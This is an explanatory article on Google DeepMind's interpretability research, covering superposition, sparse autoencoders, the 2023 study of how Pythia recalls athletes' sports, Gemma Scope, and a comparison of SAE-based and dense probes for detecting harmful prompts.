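# Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team on neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

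## Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. A large language model contains billions of learned weights, and for every piece of text it computes a new set of intermediate values, called activations. Nobody can explain the model by reading these numbers one at a time, so researchers first need to decide what parts to divide it into so that people can understand it. The smallest obvious part is the single neuron. Other options are a direction in the space of activations, a unit of a second network trained to re-describe the first, or a large block whose internals researchers agree not to examine.

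Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, tried in 2023 to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up which sport an athlete plays, and largely failed. In 2024 the team focused on sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations with a small number of active units, and released a large collection of them called Gemma Scope. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on the team's behalf that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than linear probes, a much simpler tool, and that the team was making sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

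### What a neuron does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-3 that vector has 12,288 entries. Every layer then adds its output to the vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and it carries all the information that passes between layers.

A standard transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") then processes each token position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps roughly like this:

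$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Because each step only adds, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have contributed since. (Pythia, the family of open models that the team used in 2023, runs the two parts side by side, so its MLP layers take in $x_{\text{pre}}$ instead. The adding works the same way.)

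The MLP layer is a wide row of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed input direction, passes the result through a non-linear function, and adds a multiple of a fixed output direction back to the stream:

$$a_i = \sigma(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i \, w^{\text{out}}_i + b_{\text{out}}$$

The simplest choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The context determines how large $a_i$ is, but not the direction of $w^{\text{out}}_i$. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) builds on this, treating each neuron as a fixed vector that the context scales. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each of its 96 layers, about 4.7 million in all.

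Many newer models use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two input directions, which give two results. It applies the non-linear function to one result, then multiplies it by the other. The neuron's value can be large and either positive or negative, so it can add or subtract its output direction. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study gated neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard explanation of why one might expect a single neuron to be meaningful, but not a single entry of the residual stream. If one rotates the whole residual stream and undoes the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model behaves identically, even though every entry of the stream now holds a different number. The individual entries therefore have no special status. The non-linear function in the MLP layer acts on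 each neuron separately, so a rotation just before it would change what the layer computes. This gives training some reason to align properties of the input with single neurons, but does not guarantee that it will.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

In InceptionV1, a closely studied image classifier, many neurons in the early layers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. But one well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that fires on several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and most neurons in language models seemed to be polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about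 it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Polysemanticity can have more than one cause. Suppose a model represents two properties of its input, called features A and B. Feature A sets two neurons to 1 and 0.5, while feature B sets them to 0.5 and 1. Both neurons look polysemantic because the features lie at an angle to the neurons, so each neuron responds to both features. But there are only two features for two neurons, and anyone who knows these four numbers can work out from the neurons' activations exactly how much of A and B is present.

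Superposition is a bolder hypothesis about the cause. It holds that a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If that is right, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so some neurons must respond to more than one. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so a model has room for many features that overlap only slightly. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, the others appear to be slightly active too.

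The smallest interesting case fits on a sheet of paper. Take three features and only two dimensions, and give the features unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$u_1 = (1, 0), \quad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of the three vectors is −0.5. The sum of the active features' vectors stores those features, and the dot product of that sum with a feature's vector reads the feature back. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the sum is $u_1$ and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving the correct values 1, 0 and 0, so in this case two dimensions represent three features without loss.

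If the first and second features are active together, each has a readout of 0.5, which is 1 from itself plus −0.5 from the other. The third has a readout of −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. The right two features are therefore recovered, but at half their true strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel, every readout is 0, and the information is lost.

Superposition works best when features are rarely active together. The obvious alternative to the triangle is to store two features perfectly and always guess the third's average value. If each feature is active independently with probability $p$, always at strength 1, the triangle has an expected squared error of $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$, because it goes wrong only when features coincide. The alternative has an error of $p(1-p)$, because it goes wrong whenever the third feature differs from its average. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/3$,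 and at $p = 0.01$ the triangle's is about 65 times smaller. Many properties of text are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues give the example that most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King.

The ReLU matters as much as the rarity of the features, because without it the two readings of −0.5 would count as errors even with a single active feature. Positive overlaps cause more trouble because a ReLU lets them through, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reserves the term "harmful interference" for these. A small negative bias before the ReLU can still remove them if they are weak enough.

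Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to test whether training would produce such an arrangement. Their model compresses a vector of features $x$ through a narrower layer and reconstructs it as $\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$, where each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and the loss weights errors on important features more heavily. When the features were always active, a network with five features and two dimensions stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. With features absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

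This is good evidence that superposition can arise from ordinary training. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because Elhage and colleagues chose the features, made them independent and decided how rare they were. They said themselves that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. Superposition is still disputed. Cammarata now argues that it was the wrong explanation for the messy neurons of InceptionV1, and blames weak tools and the design of the network's later layers. At Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still take superposition as their starting point in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

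### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is real, the natural unit of analysis is a direction, and the trouble is that nobody knows which directions to look at. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to learn them from the activations alone. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, computes a much longer vector $f$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

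Each entry of $f$ is one latent. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when the latent switches on, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt vector. There are usually far more latents than dimensions in $x$, so rebuilding $x$ would be easy if the autoencoder could use all of them. The training loss prevents that by charging for activity:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{sparsity penalty}(f)$$

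Ideally, the penalty would be the number of active latents, L0. But that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly. The basic version therefore penalises the sum of the activations, L1, and researchers measure and report L0 afterwards. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the number of active latents but makes reconstructions worse.

In the triangle example, an SAE with three latents could use $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns. Given the two-dimensional vector $u_1$, it would activate only the first latent and reconstruct the vector perfectly. A real SAE has to find such directions without prior information about whether they exist or how many there are.

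Researchers hope that latents which help to reconstruct activations sparsely will also match concepts people recognise, but they have to check this by inspection because the loss contains no term for meaning. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen latents of an SAE on Pythia-410M by reading the passages that activated each one most strongly. They judged 38 interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 4 not interpretable. That is a long way from a median score of 0, but strong activations are the easiest to interpret, and a coherent set of top passages is little evidence of what a latent does on other text. Smith and colleagues also point out that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare the latents with.

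*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team's December 2025 account of its change in research direction, explains that the team took up SAEs because they might provide an interpretable representation of any activation. One trained dictionary would then serve for every question researchers later asked.

### Probes, ablations and two kinds of explanation

A linear probe detects one property at a time. To test whether a model registers that a request is harmful, for example, a researcher records the model's activations $x$ on harmful and harmless requests and fits a linear classifier, which consists of a direction $w$ and a threshold chosen so that $w \cdot x$ is above the threshold for the harmful requests. A dense probe may use every dimension of $x$. The method is old and takes little compute. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labelled data, and it can find only properties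 that the researcher thought to label.

A successful probe shows that a linear readout can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use ablation. They replace a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measure how much worse the model performs. Tigges and colleagues, for example, ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model, and its language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that most of those weak activations matter little. Ablation can understate a component's importance, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for its removal, a problem known as self-repair.

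Probes and SAEs both explain representations, meaning what a model encodes at some point in its computation. It is considerably harder to explain a circuit, which requires saying how the weights compute one representation from another. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example. Suppose an SAE before an MLP layer has a latent for Polish surnames, and on some text this latent is important for activating another latent after the layer. The two SAEs cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the second latent, or whether the first sometimes fires without the second. This is because a typical latent is a mixture of many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, and the effect of one latent on the other changes with the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with Nanda among its authors, makes the more general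 criticism that SAEs decompose activations without decomposing the mechanisms.

Dunefsky and colleagues' own remedy was the transcoder, which has the same equations as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so that it can replace the layer. An earlier latent's direct influence on a later one at the same token is then the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. This dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

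Even this may not make the weights easy to read. Turner and colleagues argue that perfect features would have to pass through a residual stream with too few dimensions for them, so two features that never occur together could have a large weight between them that does nothing useful. A researcher can therefore know what every feature represents and still misread how the features work together. In the athlete example, a probe can establish that the model encodes "plays basketball" by the time it has processed the token "Jordan". In 2023, the team set out to find the circuit that a handful of MLP layers use to compute this from "Michael" and "Jordan".

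## The 2023 study of how Pythia looks up athletes' sports

In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They were mainly interested in superposition. Almost all earlier work on circuits had relied on finding a handful of components that accounted for most of a computation, and nobody knew how to analyze a computation shared by thousands of neurons. The team wanted one worked example from a real language model.

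Facts seemed a good place to look for superposition. A model can finish learning an algorithmic skill, but there are always more facts to learn, so training should favor packing them tightly. Facts also rarely interfere with one another, since the model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token. The team guessed that a model like GPT-3 stores more facts than it has neurons. A model also can't store facts about a person in the vector of a single token, because "Adam Smith" shares one token with "Adam Driver" and the other with "Will Smith".

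### From a whole model to five MLP layers

The team took athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football from Wikidata, a public database, and kept the 1,500 for whom Pythia put more than 50% probability on the right sport. Filtering by accuracy alone can let in lucky guesses. If the model picked one of the three sports at random for a thousand athletes it had never heard of, it would be right for about 333 of them. The 50% threshold, which applied to the model's whole vocabulary, reduces that problem. Every prompt began with the same example, Tiger Woods and golf, to make the task clear without favouring any of the three answers.

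Before looking at neurons, Google DeepMind's researchers cut away the parts of the model that the task did not need, working backwards from the answer. They replaced one component's output at a time with its output for an athlete who plays a different sport, and let the swap affect only the direct path to the answer. A few attention heads mattered, and these mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport had to be represented there already. The most important was head 20 in layer 16. Multiplying its weights by the model's output weights for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" gives a linear probe that needs no training. When the team replaced the rest of the model with this probe, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

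The same probe could read the sport with about 90% accuracy after layer 6 of the model's 32. Deleting everything before the name and replacing the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average lowered this accuracy only to 85%.

For a two-token name, attention in layers 0 and 1 of the reduced circuit brings the first name to the surname's position, where the residual stream then holds roughly the sum of a vector for each name. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. The reduced circuit gets the sport right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

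In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how the same model uses the result of the lookup. Some later heads extract "basketball" from Jordan's name even when the prompt asks which country he is from. Other heads raise the probability of many answers of the requested kind, such as countries, whoever the person is. The right answer ends up most likely because both kinds of head raise its probability. This fits the reduced circuit, in which the lookup depends only on the name.

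### Why the lookup needs an AND

Suppose $f$ is any linear function of the summed name vectors. Then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

because both sides contain the same four vectors. Jordan and Duncan both played basketball. If $f$ is a basketball score and gives each of them 1, the scores of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan must also add up to 2, although the model has no reason to think that anyone of either name plays basketball. To recognise only the real players, it has to respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but to neither alone, and that takes a non-linear function.

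One neuron is enough to do this for one name:

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{is\_michael} + \text{is\_jordan} - 1)$$

Here each variable is 1 if the name is present and 0 otherwise. "Michael Jordan" gives 1, "Michael Smith" gives 0, and "Keith Smith" gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Pythia's neurons use the GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU that can do nearly the same thing.

### Single-step detokenization

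The simplest hypothesis Google DeepMind's researchers tested was that many neurons each compute an AND directly on the raw name tokens and output all the facts the model has stored about the person. They called this single-step detokenization, where detokenization means converting raw tokens into a concept. One neuron per athlete would not be superposition, so in this hypothesis each neuron represents several athletes and several neurons represent each athlete. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would compute (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan). It would wrongly fire on Tim Jordan, and it would output facts about both athletes whenever either was named. But each athlete would have a different set of neurons, so the correct facts would add up and the errors would mostly cancel out.

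If that hypothesis were right, the five layers could work without using each other's output. The team tested this by replacing what one MLP layer passes to another with its average, without changing what it passes to the heads that extract the sport. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the path started at layer 2. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because layer 2 might do something trivial that later layers rely on, such as always doubling the surname vector. Averaging would then lower performance even though no layer was using another's output in any interesting way.

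A better test used several facts about one person. Recognising "Michael Jordan" requires the same AND of first and last name for every fact about him, so the same neurons should matter each time. The team found nine facts that Pythia knew about Jordan, including the Chicago Bulls, the number 23 and the film *Space Jam*. It then ablated the neurons of layers 2 to 6 one at a time and measured how much each ablation impaired recall of each fact. These effects correlated very weakly between facts. The one moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA, 1984, and an Olympic year, 1992, perhaps because both answers are years. Jordan is only one athlete, and self-repair can hide what a neuron does. But in the simple form of the hypothesis the neurons work independently, so ablating them one by one should have been a fair test.

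The last test asked which neurons do the AND. For any quantity in the model, such as a neuron's activation, the team defined the non-linear excess as

$$E(A, B) - E(\neg A, B) - E(A, \neg B) + E(\neg A, \neg B)$$

where $A$ means that the first name is Michael, $B$ means that the surname is Jordan, and $E$ is the average over all names that fit. An AND scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A plain sum of the two variables scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and an OR scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

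A neuron can have a high excess simply because an earlier neuron has done the work. The team therefore measured the excess before and after each neuron's non-linear function and counted only the increase. Two idealised neurons with a ReLU show the difference:

| | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the AND itself: before ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
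| Computes the AND itself: after ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Passes on an earlier AND: before ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Passes on an earlier AND: after ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two neurons have identical outputs, but only the one that computes the AND itself shows an increase. For the real neurons, the team took about 100 first names and 100 surnames and ran every combination. It weighted each neuron's increase by the neuron's direct effect on head 20 in layer 16, added these up, and compared the sum with the total excess in the probe's reading of the sport. The median share was about 23%, whereas it would be close to 100% if single-step detokenization were correct. The team warned that this was a difference of differences of differences and involved many subjective choices, but said the result held up when it varied them. Together with the Jordan facts, this result is enough to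 reject the strong form of the hypothesis.

### Hash and lookup

If the layers do build on each other, there must be something in between the name and the sport. The team next guessed that the model first hashes each full name, scrambling it into a vector nearly perpendicular to that of every other name, even one that shares a token. This would solve a problem with summed name vectors. If a neuron meant to fire for a list of basketball players reads the sums directly, and its input is positive for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then by the equation above its input must also be positive for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. With hashed names, later neurons could recognise any list of names without firing for the wrong ones. They could also use different lists for "plays basketball" and "plays in Chicago", which would account for the low correlations between the Jordan facts.

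Under the strong form of the hash and lookup hypothesis, some layers only scramble and later layers only look up. A probe for the sport should then do no better than chance throughout the scrambling layers and improve suddenly afterwards. The team trained probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest, with ten random splits per layer. Probes on the summed name vectors were already about 50% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing, probably because some names contain a token that points to one famous athlete. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly across the layers, except for a marked step between layers 4 and 5.

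Pure scrambling should also have the same effect on famous and invented names. The team made unknown names by recombining the athletes' first names and surnames, and found that the MLP layers' outputs were larger for known names. This difference already appeared at layer 1, before the lookup, so the strong form also fails.

One result was more favourable. The team took the midpoint of a layer's outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and the midpoint of its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. For a linear layer the two points would coincide. The team divided the distance between them by the distance obtained when arbitrary unknown names replaced the swapped pair. The ratio is near 0 if the layer preserves the linear structure and near 1 if the swapped names are no closer than the unknown ones. For most MLP layers it was 60–70%. Any non-linear layer will break the structure to some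 degree, but the ratio was only 20–40% for layers with randomly shuffled weights, so training seems to have strengthened the effect. In the residual stream, which still carries the original sum, the ratio rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

This leaves a weaker version in which the early layers scramble names while also adding some information about the sport. The team thought there was probably some truth in this version, but said they could neither prove nor refute it because almost any result is compatible with "partly hashing, partly lookup".

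### The baseball neuron

The team also found an interpretable neuron. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) is more active on baseball players than on other athletes. Its ROC AUC is 89.3%, which means it is more active on a randomly chosen baseball player than on a randomly chosen other athlete 89.3% of the time. The model also uses this neuron. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559, a large effect for one of about 50,000 neurons.

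The neuron's input and output directions have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it partly amplifies evidence of baseball already in the residual stream. However, it still separated the players with an AUC of 83% after the team removed its output direction and two other baseball directions from its input.

The team published one experiment as a lesson, because they had briefly misread its result as evidence that the neuron looked up individual athletes. They removed from each athlete's vector everything that lay in the space spanned by the other 1,500 or so, which seemed to leave only information specific to that person. The neuron still did better than chance on the remainder, with an AUC of about 60%. But this could also happen if every baseball player's vector were a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise. The other athletes' noisy vectors wouldn't span the shared direction exactly,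 so some of it would survive the removal.

L5N6045 is probably polysemantic. In news articles it fired on baseball and sometimes on other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also fired on "External" in "External links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that firing on "goal" might make sense because the neuron also suppresses American football, and goalkeepers play soccer. The team had not investigated the neuron's behaviour on general text in detail.

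### Multi-token embeddings and the limits of explanation

Nanda and colleagues proposed treating the early MLP layers as a black box that assigns a vector, which they called a multi-token embedding, to a whole name. Researchers already do this with the table that assigns a vector to each token at the start of every language model, since they don't look for a mechanism behind it. Linear probes can read a person's sport and other attributes from the multi-token embedding, and researchers can study how later layers use these attributes, which is where the team expected most of the interesting computation to happen.

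The evidence for this comes mainly from athletes, and the team said that multi-step reasoning about facts might work differently. The team also tested a stronger claim, that early layers process only nearby tokens. They cut passages down to the last few tokens and compared the residual stream with the one from the full text. The two were most similar in the early layers and became less similar until about layer 10, but even with ten tokens of context they usually differed. Punctuation and common words such as "the" depended most on distant text. The early layers therefore specialise in nearby tokens but also use distant ones.

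Google DeepMind's researchers argued that there may have been no mechanism to find. A macrofeature is a property that many examples share, such as "the first name is George", and a microfeature is one that picks out a single example, such as "is Michael Jordan". In a pure memorisation task, knowing some of the answers does not help with the others, beyond showing which answers are common. No macrofeature available at the start can therefore help with the task, because if one did, the model could generalise from it. This means the intermediate steps can only be arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on for every athlete. One can list these outputs for every neuron, and the lists sum to the right answers, but this only restates the lookup table.

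Recalling athletes' sports is not quite pure memorisation. The probe's 50% accuracy on the summed name vectors shows that rules of thumb can solve part of the task, and the argument applies to the rest. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, where no rule of thumb exists, and found these networks no easier to interpret.

I think the weak point is the step from "no useful macrofeatures" to "nothing readable".

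The team recognised that a memory could be laid out legibly, for example with one neuron per person, but thought this too wasteful for a model to use. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, report something close to it in Qwen2.5-7B, a newer open model. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across different prompts about that person or place, and 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5. When they multiplied the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

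The researchers also replaced each name with a placeholder and switched on the neuron for that entity. On 109 questions that the model could normally answer, the right answer was among its top five guesses 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. They tuned how strongly to activate the neuron for each entity, which inflates the 63.3% figure.

These results make a legible memory more plausible than it looked in 2023, at least for famous names. They do not solve the Pythia problem, because Yona and colleagues did not test Pythia, the effects were weaker in the six other models they tried, and finding a neuron that identifies Obama does not explain how later layers produce the name of his spouse. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, go further and argue that even facts spread over many neurons are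 readable.

The 2023 study used 1,500 facts to study five layers of about 10,000 neurons each, which Nanda and colleagues acknowledged left the problem under-determined. They expected Pythia to know more than 50,000 facts, so the dataset did not cover most of what those neurons do. The two hypotheses came largely from Nanda's intuition, and very many others were possible. After six or seven months of full-time work, the team had essentially given up, though they did not rule out that someone else might succeed.

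The team had not tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which became popular after most of the work was done. It said it would probably use them if starting again, but doubted that they would explain the circuit. An SAE would likely find latents for the first name, the surname and the sport, and a very wide one might find a latent for "is Michael Jordan". These latents would describe the stages of the lookup but, as in the example of the Polish surnames, not how the weights compute each stage from the previous one.

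A commenter, LawrenceC, agreed and offered a harder case. Language models can sometimes recite canary strings, random sequences that people put into documents to detect whether a model has trained on them. These strings have no internal structure for an SAE to find. LawrenceC hoped that no interesting reasoning depends much on this kind of memory, so that researchers could recognise the circuits that use facts without knowing how the model stores them.

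The team took a similar view in 2023. It saw its failure as meaningful evidence against fully reverse-engineering a model, but was not much more pessimistic about whether interpretability could be useful. About a year later, Nanda still rated the circuit analysis among the most trustworthy studies of factual recall, but called the results "fairly negative" and said the project had taken much longer than it should have. By then, Nanda had mostly concluded that researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders, and described the study as a useful reason to move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

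## The Gemma Scope autoencoders and their test against linear probes

Training a linear probe takes little computing power, but training a good sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a lot. In early 2024 most SAEs for larger models covered a single layer, and several of the best-known ones were trained on models that outsiders could not download. Google DeepMind's team decided to train and publish SAEs for every layer of two open models. It first changed the rule for when a latent is active.

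### JumpReLU

Suppose the encoder gives a latent the value 0.9 when its concept is present, but 0.4 on some texts where the concept is absent. A ReLU passes both numbers on, so the latent fires when it shouldn't. Lowering the latent's bias by 0.5 prevents this, but also reduces the 0.9 to 0.4, which understates how strongly the concept is present.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$ instead. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero:

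$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.9 stays 0.9.

The usual L1 penalty has a similar fault, because training can lower it by making correct activations too small. The team charged a fixed price $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its size:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

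Here $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is L0. As a threshold moves, L0 changes in jumps for any single input, but the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly. Raising a threshold slightly switches the latent off on the few inputs where its value was just above the old threshold. For each of these inputs, the penalty falls by $\lambda$, but the reconstruction usually gets worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the balance between these two effects from inputs close to the threshold, and training moves the threshold until they cancel. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as two other recent designs with the same number of active latents.

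### Gemma Scope

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) applied this design to Google's open Gemma 2 models. For the 2B and 9B models, they trained SAEs on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream after the MLP.

| Gemma 2 model | Coverage | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2B (26 layers) | all layers, three places | about 16,000 and 65,000 |
| 9B (42 layers) | all layers, three places | about 16,000 and 131,000 |
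| 27B (46 layers) | residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34 | about 131,000 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 | about 16,000 and 131,000 |

A few residual-stream SAEs for the 2B and 9B models had about a million latents. The main release contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of these latents probably overlap. Most of the SAEs came in several versions with different values of $\lambda$, which brought the total to more than 2,000 SAEs. Training them took over 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

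The team measured the SAEs' quality by comparing the number of active latents with the accuracy of the reconstruction. Its main test of accuracy replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. A simpler test measured how much of the variance in the activations the SAE failed to reproduce. SAEs on the residual stream did about as well as the others on the simpler test but harmed the model's predictions more. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that the harm was greater because every later layer reads the residual stream, whereas a single layer's output is only a small part of it.

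People also rated how interpretable the latents were, and another test measured how well a language model could predict each latent's activations from a written explanation. Neither method showed much difference between JumpReLU and the alternatives. Smith and colleagues later warned that averaging such scores over all latents can mislead, and recommended giving more weight to latents that fire often. For example, an SAE would have an excellent average score if a hundred thousand latents each detected one particular pair of tokens, even if a small set of uninterpretable latents did all the reconstruction.

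### The test on harmful requests

A good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE is useful for anything else, so the team looked for a task that other people cared about and that it could score without referring to interpretability. It chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data.

A probe that does well on its training data may have learned a quirk of the dataset, such as one source ending its prompts with brackets, rather than what harmful requests have in common. A test set from the same sources contains the same quirk, so only an out-of-distribution (OOD) test exposes the mistake. A dense probe can combine every dimension of the activations, so it has many ways to pick up such quirks. The team expected a probe restricted to a few latents to do better on new data. If harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger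 and violence, and the SAE has a latent for each, a sparse probe should find those latents and ignore most of the rest.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The team added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model comply, to some harmful requests. It also turned some harmful-looking requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The label depended on what the user wanted, whether or not the jailbreak worked. The OOD set used other datasets, two jailbreaks not used in training and new harmless transformations. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples. The probes read the residual stream at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

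The dense probe had a ROC AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. Single latents did worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap, and with about 20 they fitted the training data well. But their performance fell more than the dense probe's on the out-of-distribution data, although the team had predicted it would fall less.

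The original SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe because they had learned from ordinary documents, even when the activations came from the chat model. The team finetuned them on real chat replies, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better than finetuning.

The team also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions and compared them with dense probes on the original activations. Performance fell by only 0.0018 on test data from the training distribution, but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution data, or 0.039 after finetuning. The SAEs had discarded information that mattered on unfamiliar prompts. The losses can't come from restricting a probe to a few latents, because these probes could use every dimension.

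Smith and colleagues could not say how much of the sparse probes' failure came from this. "Harmful intent" might not reduce to a few concepts, especially if it depends on the values of the people who label the data. An SAE might also represent accidental patterns in a dataset as neatly as it represents danger or violence, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the right latents. SAE probes also could not have improved much on a score of 0.999. A near tie was the best realistic result, and the team had said beforehand that it would find one encouraging if the SAE probe worked in a meaningfully different way.

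SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the dense probe also benefited from the use of SAEs.

### Probing on 113 datasets

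Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). It covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as determining whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model.

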